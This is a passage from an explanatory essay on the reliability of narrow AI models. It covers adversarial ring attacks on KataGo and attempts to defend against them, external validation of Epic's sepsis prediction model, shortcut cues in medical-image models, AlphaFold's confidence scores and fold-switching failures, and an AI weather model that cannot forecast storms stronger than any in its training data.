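People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, was one level below the top amateur rank, according to the Financial Times. Pelrine studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the KGS server, a version of KataGo that the team had no part in. Pelrine won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, enough of an advantage for a professional to beat practically anyone.

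Other Go programs share the flaw. The trained attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although it had never trained against either and was still predicting KataGo's replies. Those rates are low, but a beginner should win no games against such programs. Pelrine beat Leela Zero by hand, and other players used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. When Wu gave ring positions to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, all three badly misjudged them. Matches between these programs would therefore have been a poor way to discover the flaw.

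### Three attempts at a defense

In December 2022 Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, started from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers against this defense and two others.

One of them beat the December 2023 version of KataGo with a different form of ring. Another found an unrelated mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. Wu added examples of both to KataGo's training, and by May 2024 the two attackers' win rates had fallen to 3% and zero in the settings where they had done well. Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older attacker to the May 2024 version, which took another 293 processor-days. The adapted attacker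 won 75% of games at 4,096 visits by building a bigger ring.

For the second defense, the team alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. With a modest amount of search, KataGo usually learned to beat the attacker it was training against, and it continued to beat the earlier ones. The ninth attacker, which it hadn't trained against, still won more than half its games at 4,096 visits. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, which limited the number of rounds.

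The third defense tested Wu's explanation. The team trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a design that can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. It played at about the level of top humans and won two of three games against professionals. It also lost to ring attacks, including a few games to the original attacker, so the convolutional design can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes. The transformer also became more vulnerable as it grew stronger during training.

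| Defended program | New attacker's method | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Bigger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
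| | | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last attacker took more compute to train than its target because the target, a transformer, had only a short training run. The defenses stopped some attacks from working against deep search and generally made new ones harder to find. The results stop at May 2024, when KataGo began releasing larger, stronger networks that the team did not attack.

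Human players see the various rings as the same trick, and someone who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against the rest. Training KataGo to defend against one ring didn't teach it to defend against the others. Researchers could describe the flaw well enough to predict roughly what form it would take next, but they couldn't fix it.

### Known strength, unknown weakness

The first of the four tests is whether the error rate can be forecast. KataGo does well on it against ordinary opponents and very badly against opponents trained to beat it. Even the people running an attack had trouble predicting whether it would succeed. The original ring attacker made little progress for a few hundred processor-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search, so a developer who sees an attack stall can't safely conclude that the program is secure.

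Developers already knew about some kinds of error. Go programs had trouble with ladders, which are long diagonal chases across the board, and with certain complicated openings, and Wu had fixed both in KataGo by hand. But as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw involving the ring before their attacker did, even though professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for about three years.

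KataGo also fails the tests on spotting individual errors and on visible failure, at least if users rely on its own estimates. A 99% chance of winning looks the same whether the position is won or lost. This also affects research that still relies on KataGo's judgments. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) uses its win rates at 2,000 visits as ground truth for positions from human games. Dangerous rings are rare in such games, so few of these win rates are likely to be wrong for this reason, but a high win rate doesn't help identify the wrong ones.

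Defenders of narrow models can fairly reply that this failure needs an opponent who sets out to cause it. A notable ring appears in top professional play only once every few years. KataGo also never did anything worse than lose a game of Go, so the exclusion claim held. And once researchers had found the flaw, they could describe it precisely enough for a spectator to see the danger on a board, whereas the assessors that forecast a language model's errors give only probabilities.

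The reply is convincing for a practice partner or a teaching tool. It is much weaker for a narrow system that screens payments or guards a network, where someone profits from finding the rare input it gets wrong. The precise description also came only after an attack that used 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. Searches that need less computing may help developers find such flaws before attackers do. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one, MADRID, which doesn't need to train an opponent to find situations where game-playing agents fail.

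Tseng and colleagues call a system "human-robust" if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently get a substantially better result. None of the defended programs met this standard. An amateur could have saved any of them from a ring by capturing the stones inside it in time, although an amateur watching only for rings would have missed the two-stone gift.

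## Hospital prediction models: the Epic sepsis alert and chest X-ray readers

Researchers found KataGo's worst mistakes by training an opponent to find them. Hospital prediction models face distribution shift all the time, even without an opponent, because hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and practices.

Epic Systems, which makes the electronic record software in many American hospitals, built one of the most widely used hospital prediction models. It calculates a sepsis risk score from each patient's record and alerts staff when the score is high. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but at first doctors often can't tell whether a patient has sepsis.

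### A simple model that missed its forecast

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. It is a penalized logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of predictive model. Each input x, such as a temperature or a lab result, has a fixed weight w, and the model converts the weighted sum into a risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

During training, the penalty keeps the weights small so that the model doesn't fit chance patterns. Anyone who has the weights can see exactly how the model reached a score. If simplicity makes failures predictable, as Dobbe's argument suggests, this model should have done well.

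Epic built its sepsis prediction model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, a University of Michigan team published a test on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63.

Michigan's hospital set its alert threshold at a score of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. At that setting the model flagged 18% of all patients and still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were correct, was 12%. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that staff would have to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic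 Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. But *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from three studies and eleven sites and found an AUROC of 0.65, with a confidence interval (0.61 to 0.70) entirely below Epic's AUROC range.

An alert with poor overall accuracy can still help. MetroHealth, a Cleveland health system, reports that when staff could see the warnings from Epic's algorithm, flagged emergency patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of the hospital than patients who received usual care.

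### Labels, inputs and patients

Part of the gap comes from how Epic defined sepsis. Its developers identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign differently, and dated each case from when a clinician intervened with antibiotics or lab tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. In effect, the model predicted when clinicians would recognize sepsis, and clinicians miss cases. Epic did define the right answer beforehand, as Relins and Birks expect of a narrow tool's developers, but hospitals needed a different definition.

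The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which made this worse. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis an hour later. In the records this looks like a successful early warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured the effect on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They scored the model three times, each time discarding more of the predictions it made late in a stay.

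| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until clinicians first ordered a related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these hospital stays. Alerts that came before any doctor had acted were right 5% of the time, about as often as picking patients at random would have been.

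Part of the drop in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47 occurs because there is less data early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that used no clinicians' orders, only data such as vital signs, nursing scores and past visits. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. By that comparison, more than half of the Epic model's drop would have happened even if it had not used clinicians' orders.

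The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The Epic model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions, and more cancer patients. The researchers suggest that sepsis is hard to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

Patel and colleagues list the figures for each of the nine hospitals. The two with the most sepsis, at about 12% of patients, had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56, while the two with the least had 0.72. Across all nine, the correlation between the sepsis rate and the AUROC is about −0.8, but it shrinks to about −0.2 without the two hospitals at 12%. For example, among the remaining seven, one hospital with 6.5% sepsis had an AUROC of 0.60, and another with 8.2% had 0.70. The sepsis rate would therefore have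 been a useful warning sign at the two hospitals with the most sepsis, but of very little use for predicting the model's performance at the other seven.

A model's performance can also decline over time at a single hospital. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) used a decade of public hospital data to train imitations of commercial sepsis models. The AUROC of one imitation, which used the same inputs as Epic's model, fell from 0.73 to 0.53 over the decade. It was a neural network, while Epic's model is a regression, so the exact figures may not apply to Epic's model.

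### The second version at four health systems

In 2022, Epic released a new sepsis model that uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic also switched to the international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can now fine-tune the model on data from their own past patients.

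Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned the new model. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The old model, running silently on the same patients, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. Counting only the scores from before clinicians first acted lowered the new model's AUROC only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so Epic had largely fixed the first version's worst known fault, its weaker performance before clinicians acted.

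The model may still depend partly on doctors' actions. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. Its AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for scores from before the first lactate test. Doctors often order that test when they suspect sepsis.

To compare the four systems, Wong and colleagues found the score at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

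| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Stays without sepsis that trigger no alert | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

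MetroHealth has the best AUROC but not the best positive predictive value, because the latter also depends on how common sepsis is. If s is the share of sepsis cases the model catches, c the share of other stays that it correctly leaves alone, and p the share of stays with sepsis, then

positive predictive value = s·p / (s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p))

At Michigan, 4.1% of patients had sepsis. The alert flagged 60% of them and 17% of the patients without sepsis, so 2.5% of all patients received a true alert and 16.3% a false one. Only about 13% of alerts were therefore correct. A hospital can't work out how many of its own alerts will be false from another hospital's AUROC alone, because it also needs its own sepsis rate and the right alert threshold.

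The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so copying another hospital's setting is risky. With Michigan's threshold, Emory would have caught more than 60% of its cases but had more false alarms, which its staff would probably have noticed within days. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%, perhaps far fewer. Its staff might not have noticed, because a patient whose score stays below the threshold produces no alert, and someone has to go back through the records to count the missed cases.

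A score of 37 doesn't mean a 37% risk, and after fine-tuning the same score may indicate different risks at two hospitals. Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). At Tufts Medicine, a Boston-area system that tested the model without fine-tuning, that threshold caught 62% of sepsis cases. It would have caught fewer than 60% at Michigan and more at Emory.

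Epic told TechTarget that most studies in the meta-analysis by Patel and colleagues covered its first-generation models, and that it already advises customers to validate and customize models locally (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). That advice is sensible, but it also implies that results from elsewhere are not enough.

Epic did identify one limit in advance, warning that scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis during that period. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan, because hospitals differ in how quickly they draw and process blood. Of every 100 sepsis cases at Michigan, 30 began before the model had a usable score, and it caught about 42 of the other 70.

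### A weakness that became predictable

The nine-hospital study explained the first model's failures only after they had happened, but by 2026 someone who had read it could have correctly guessed where the new model would do worse. Michigan and Oregon, where it did worse than at Emory and MetroHealth, supplied data from large referral hospitals with complicated patients.

The same pattern appears inside hospitals. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.95 for emergency patients whom nurses had rated "less urgent" and 0.74 for those who needed immediate care. The AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. At Tufts, the AUROC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69.

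Some of this is a statistical effect, because a high AUROC is easier to reach in a varied group of patients, as it was for language models on mixed sets of easy and hard questions. But the signs of sepsis are also less informative in sicker patients. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared nine services within one hospital and found that only lactate was associated with sepsis in all of them. In some services, familiar markers such as the white blood cell count did not distinguish patients with sepsis from the rest.

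This is good evidence for the characterization claim. Several independent teams found the same weakness in both versions of the model, and hospitals can act on it, for example by relying less on the alert in intensive care. Hospitals know which groups of patients the model handles badly, but not which patients in those groups it will miss.

### How the method of scoring changes the result

The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays five days gets 480. Researchers usually keep only the highest score from each stay, but staff deal with alerts one at a time.

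Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the Epic sepsis alert in two ways on the same 31,951 stays at Tufts. The usual method counted each stay once, using the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest of the whole stay if it never did. The other method went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score from the past two hours, and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight. The AUROC was 0.86 by stay and 0.62 by prediction. The positive predictive value was 14.5% by stay and about 4% by prediction, or 6 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

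The usual method overstates the model's performance in at least two ways. It ignores false alarms that a sepsis patient triggered days before falling ill, because they lie outside the eight-hour window. It also compares stays of very different lengths. Patients with sepsis stayed almost a week, while those without it typically left within five hours and so had little time to trigger a false alarm.

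Many hospitals mute repeated alerts so that staff are interrupted less often. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing. An early false alarm can mute a later, correct alert. The software around a model can therefore add failures that don't show up when the model is tested alone.

The gap at Tufts is probably larger than most. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, from 0.82–0.92 when measured by hospital stay to 0.75–0.85 when measured by prediction over the next 12 hours. The health systems they studied had fine-tuned the model, while Tufts hadn't. Even so, staff at those systems would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within those 12 hours.

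A sepsis model's measured accuracy also depends on how the evaluator defines sepsis. Dutta and colleagues scored the same model on the same 198,494 encounters using three standard definitions. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. None of these definitions necessarily matches what doctors want from an alert. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the onset of sepsis under the consensus definition. Sepsis prediction is as narrow a task as reading a digit on an envelope, but it lacks a single agreed standard for the right answer.

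### One model that traveled well and one that didn't

Sepsis Watch, a deep learning model from Duke University's health system, recalculates each emergency patient's risk every hour from inputs such as age, vital signs and medication. Its developers warned in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that their experience came from one center and might not carry over to others.

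Sepsis Watch did perform well at new hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system, and found AUROCs from 0.91 to 0.96. False alarms would still be common, since the average positive predictive value across thresholds was only about 18% to 25%. A 2026 review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, calls results like these uncommon. Testing in emergency departments probably helped, because Epic's new model also does best there.

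Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues reported the opposite result in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*. They trained a neural network on American intensive care records and applied it, without retraining, to 40,132 admissions at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Its AUROC fell from 0.84 on the American patients to 0.67 in Berlin. The difficulty of predicting sepsis in intensive care can't explain the drop, since the American patients were in intensive care too. The labels may explain part of it, because the Berlin data had no laboratory cultures and the team instead inferred a suspected infection from at least three days of antibiotics.

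The Berlin doctors could not have predicted from the American results that they would get 0.67 rather than 0.84. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies of sepsis models and found an average AUROC of 0.91, with a confidence interval for that average of 0.89 to 0.93. For a comparable model in a new setting, the 95% prediction interval was much wider, from 0.66 to 0.98, which includes the results from both Berlin and Summa. A hospital that buys such a model could get an excellent one or a nearly useless one, and it can't tell which from the published average.

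### Accidental cues in medical images

The Berlin team's network also received a marker for each missing measurement. A missing test is informative because doctors order tests when they are worried, but Do and colleagues note that these markers may also encode one hospital's habits. Models that read medical images can pick up the same kind of accidental cue from the pixels, where it is much harder to notice.

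The classic demonstration that a chest X-ray model can perform worse on images from a new source is by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of the images showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where about 1% did. A network could tell which of the two sources an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gave an AUROC of 0.86 for pneumonia, without any examination of the lungs. The trained model scored 0.93 on new images from the same two sources and 0.82 on images from a third, where knowing the source did not help.

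*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) describes a similar problem from early in the pandemic. Developers had often taken their COVID-19 images from one collection and their healthy images from another. The resulting models looked nearly perfect on held-out images from the same collections but did far worse on images from other hospitals. They relied partly on features such as the letters technicians place on the film to mark left and right.

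Models can also rely on cues from the scanner. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a hip fracture model that received only the raw X-rays but depended heavily on the scanner's model and brand and on the date of the order. When researchers compared patients matched on these features, its performance dropped significantly. Buying a new scanner could therefore make such a model perform worse, even if the hospital's patients stayed the same.

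Radiologists and developers now know to look for hospital, scanner and marker effects, so these errors no longer surprise them. But there is no obvious limit to the cues a network could use. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient drank beer or ate refried beans. The networks did better than chance, although nothing in a knee shows either habit. They presumably used differences between clinics, machines and groups of patients. Hill has warned that when developers block one cue, a network may switch to another, much as KataGo learned to resist one ring and then lost to a bigger one.

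## Protein-structure and weather models beyond their training data

Protein-structure and weather models should suit the characterization claim well. Researchers can measure a protein's shape or a hurricane's wind speed, whereas doctors disagree about when sepsis begins. Physics is also the same everywhere, while patients and scanners differ between hospitals. The models' weak point is that their training data cover only part of what physics allows, namely the proteins biologists have managed to image and the storms of recent decades.

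### How AlphaFold produces its confidence scores

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind published in 2021, predicts the position of every atom from the sequence of residues. It relies heavily on the sequences of related proteins, lined up residue by residue, because two residues that tend to change together from one species to another probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

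AlphaFold 2 gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. (AlphaFold 3 gives one to each atom.) The pLDDT is a prediction of the residue's lDDT, an accuracy score that biologists can calculate only once they know the real structure. They take the distances from the residue to all others within 15 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter), find the share that the model predicted correctly to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, and average the four shares. If a residue has 20 neighbors and the prediction is right for 10, 14, 18 and 20 of them at the four tolerances, the shares are 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%, so the lDDT is 77.5.

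A small network attached to AlphaFold makes the forecast. During training, DeepMind compared AlphaFold's predictions with known structures, calculated the lDDT of each residue, and taught the small network to predict which of 50 equal bands it fell into. For a new protein, the network assigns a probability p to each band, and pLDDT is the average of the bands' midpoints m, weighted by those probabilities:

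pLDDT = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + p₅₀m₅₀

The small network is an assessor, like those that predict language models' errors, but it predicts the size of an error from AlphaFold's internal activity.

Because pLDDT depends only on a residue's surroundings, it misses a common kind of mistake. Many proteins consist of compact parts joined by a flexible link, and AlphaFold can predict each part correctly but misplace them relative to each other. The predicted aligned error estimates this kind of error. For residues i and j, it is a forecast, in ångströms, of how far residue j would be from its real position if the predicted structure were laid over the real one so that residue i matched exactly. Another small network learns to make this forecast in much the same way, from AlphaFold's internal description of each pair of residues. If the values are low within each part but high between them, a biologist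 can trust the parts but not their arrangement.

AlphaFold 3 predicts a structure by starting from random atom positions and gradually removing the noise. An ordinary training step covers only a small part of that process, so it produces no finished structure to score. DeepMind therefore added a shortened run of the whole process to training and scored the result.

In its 2021 paper, DeepMind compared pLDDT, AlphaFold's predicted accuracy score, with the actual lDDT for 10,795 protein chains. The correlation was 0.76 and the best-fitting line was close to equality, so biologists could treat a score as a rough estimate of the actual lDDT. However, pLDDT accounted for only about 58% of the variation in accuracy. All the chains had structures in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental results, so the comparison is weaker evidence about proteins that are hard to image.

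Low scores are also informative. Many proteins have disordered regions, which keep moving and have no fixed shape. AlphaFold usually draws them as long, floating loops, and a pLDDT below 50 is strongly associated with disorder, according to *The Disordome Paradigm*, a 2026 review. *Intrinsic protein disorder and conditional folding in AlphaFoldDB* (Piovesan, Monzon and Tosatto, 2022) found that AlphaFold's database was highly competitive at locating these regions, although DeepMind had not built it for that purpose.

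### Proteins with two shapes

Some proteins switch between two folds, for example in response to a signal in the cell. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, generated more than 280,000 predictions for such proteins with several versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3. The success rate was 35% for proteins that were probably in AlphaFold's training data. Of seven confirmed fold switchers outside the training data, AlphaFold captured only one, even after a similar number of further predictions. AlphaFold 2's confidence scores also tended to be lower for predictions that matched the switched fold.

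*AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations* reports that, for proteins that switch between two shapes, AlphaFold typically predicts one accurately and confidently but often fails to produce the other. The high confidence score, called pLDDT, is in a sense correct, because the predicted shape is real. But pLDDT estimates how well a prediction will match one known structure, so it can't show that the protein has a second. Someone designing a drug against the second shape could get a confident, accurate prediction of the other shape instead.

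### Order that isn't there

Because AlphaFold 3 builds structures from noise, it can make a new kind of error, predicting a neatly folded structure where the protein is disordered. DeepMind reduced the problem by adding an older AlphaFold's predictions, which show disordered regions as loose loops, to the training data. DeepMind also reported that these invented structures usually get very low confidence scores.

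AlphaFold 3 still often predicts structure where none exists. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, another 2026 review, cites a figure of 22% for the share of disordered residues that AlphaFold 3 wrongly predicts to be ordered. *The Disordome Paradigm* describes a preprint in which AlphaFold 3 made confident mistakes on between a fifth and a third of residues in disordered proteins, including some where it missed real order.

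AlphaFold 2, the older model, makes a similar mistake. *Fold or flop* (2026) examined its predictions for 273 proteins that had no experimental structure but had disordered regions identified in the laboratory. The paper grouped the predictions by how crowded the residues' surroundings were. In some groups, AlphaFold 2 predicted regular structure, mostly long helices, for as many as 80% of the disordered residues. Standard quality scores didn't distinguish these false helices from real ones.

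Some of AlphaFold's apparent errors depend on context. *DisProt in 2024*, which describes a database of disordered proteins, reports several that are disordered on their own but fold when they bind to something. Calsequestrin-1, for example, folds when it binds calcium. AlphaFold predicts the folded version with high confidence. This prediction is useful for studying the protein with calcium present but misleading for studying it without, and the confidence score does not distinguish between the two cases.

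### Binding sites that can no longer bind

Drug designers need to know where a small molecule attaches to a protein. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* tests whether AlphaFold 3 and three similar models predict this correctly because they have learned the physics. One test protein was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP's negatively charged phosphate groups hold it in place by attracting positively charged parts of the enzyme. The researchers replaced the amino acids that touch ATP with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of those attractions.

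All four models still placed ATP in the same position. In a harsher test, the team filled the site with phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that leaves little room for ATP, and the predictions were still heavily biased toward the original position. ATP is very common in the Protein Data Bank, so the models had probably learned where ATP sits in enzymes like CDK2 without learning what holds it there.

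*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026) applied the same idea to whole proteins. The researchers took 200 sequences and changed between 5% and 70% of the residues, choosing the most disruptive swaps they could, such as replacing a small water-repelling residue near the middle of the chain with a large water-attracting one. They found that the predicted structures stayed the same when, physically, they should have changed, and that the confidence scores also failed.

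Few biologists would alter a protein this drastically, and a model can often predict a natural protein's structure well by relying on similar proteins in its training data. But drug resistance can arise from one or two changes in a binding site, and protein designers use AlphaFold to check whether an invented sequence will fold. Predicting resistance and checking designs both require a model that responds correctly to changes in the sequence.

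Inexact predictions can also be useful. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* recounts that AlphaFold 2's structures looked worse than experimental ones for positioning known drug molecules. But when researchers searched for new molecules, they found about as many with the predicted structures as with the experimental ones, and of similar quality.

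### A weather model trained without strong cyclones

Conventional weather models calculate forecasts from equations for air, heat and moisture, while AI weather models learn from past weather data. FourCastNet, an early example from 2022, takes 20 variables that describe the global atmosphere and predicts their values six hours later. It then uses its own output to predict the next six hours, and so on.

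*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI weather model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. The paper calls these storms gray swans, meaning events that are physically possible but too rare to appear in the record. Tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) suit the test because a single number, the sea-level air pressure at the storm's center, indicates their strength. Normal pressure is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa), and lower pressure means a stronger storm.

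The team prepared five versions of the training data for 1979 to 2015 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. One version left out every sample in which the pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which removed roughly the storms of Category 3 and above. This cut a quarter of the data, so as a control, another version left out a random quarter but kept all the strong storms. The team trained five copies of FourCastNet on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, defined as storms whose pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5.

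| Left out of the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, with no strong storms removed | Equally good |
| Strong storms throughout the tropics | Barely below 980 hPa, or weakening from the start |
| Strong storms in the Western Pacific | Well below 970 hPa for many storms |
| Strong storms in the North Atlantic | Well below 970 hPa for many storms |

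The copies that had trained without any strong tropical storms all failed in the same way. When a forecast began one day before a storm reached 988 hPa, they predicted that it would strengthen for about a day and then almost stop strengthening. When a forecast began one day after, they predicted that the storm would weaken, back toward the range they had trained on. All 255 forecasts of Hurricane Lee in 2023, run from slightly different starting conditions, stayed above 980 hPa for five days. A few forecasts for other storms did reach 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

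These failures came without warning. The model predicted a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5. Forecasters usually treat agreement among many runs as a reason for confidence, and all 255 runs agreed. Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either, because these copies did as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones.

Knowing that the forecasts are too weak isn't enough to correct them, because the model doesn't predict events above a certain strength. When a forecast reaches that limit, the actual event could be about that strong or much stronger, and no fixed correction would work for both.

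### Help from other oceans

Models trained without the strong storms of only one ocean did much better in that ocean than models trained with no strong storms at all. In the Western Pacific, forecasts for 3 of 13 storms were about as good as those of the model trained on the complete data. The other 10 were less accurate, perhaps because about half of the strong storms in the data come from that ocean, so removing them left fewer examples to learn from.

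Low pressures in the training data were not enough on their own. Even without strong tropical storms, the data contained many pressures below 988 hPa, from winter storms at higher latitudes. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that moist air releases as it rises. The boundary is therefore the strongest storm of the same physical kind anywhere in the training data, rather than a particular pressure or the strongest storm in one region.

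A follow-up study, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026), supports this. In April 2024, a storm brought Dubai about twice as much rain as any storm in that region in the training data, yet GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, forecast it eight days ahead. The researchers attribute this to comparable storms in other regions in the training data.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic law of cyclones, that the inward force from the pressure difference around the center should balance the outward forces from the spinning wind and the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 km of the center, the forecasts broke this balance whether or not the model had trained on strong storms. A forecaster who used this check to detect bad forecasts would therefore have rejected good ones too.

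Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, an old model that took little enough compute to retrain 25 times. They expect newer models to share the problem because those models learn in a similar way. Other evidence on newer models supports this expectation. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which conventional models forecast record-breaking weather better than AI models did.

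A cyclone's path, as well as its strength, can put it beyond a model's competence. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Huawei's Pangu-Weather predicts cyclone paths better than conventional models overall but does poorly on rare typhoons that suddenly turn, such as Khanun in 2023. A limit based on storm strength, stated in hectopascals, would not identify these cases.

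### DeepMind's hurricane model

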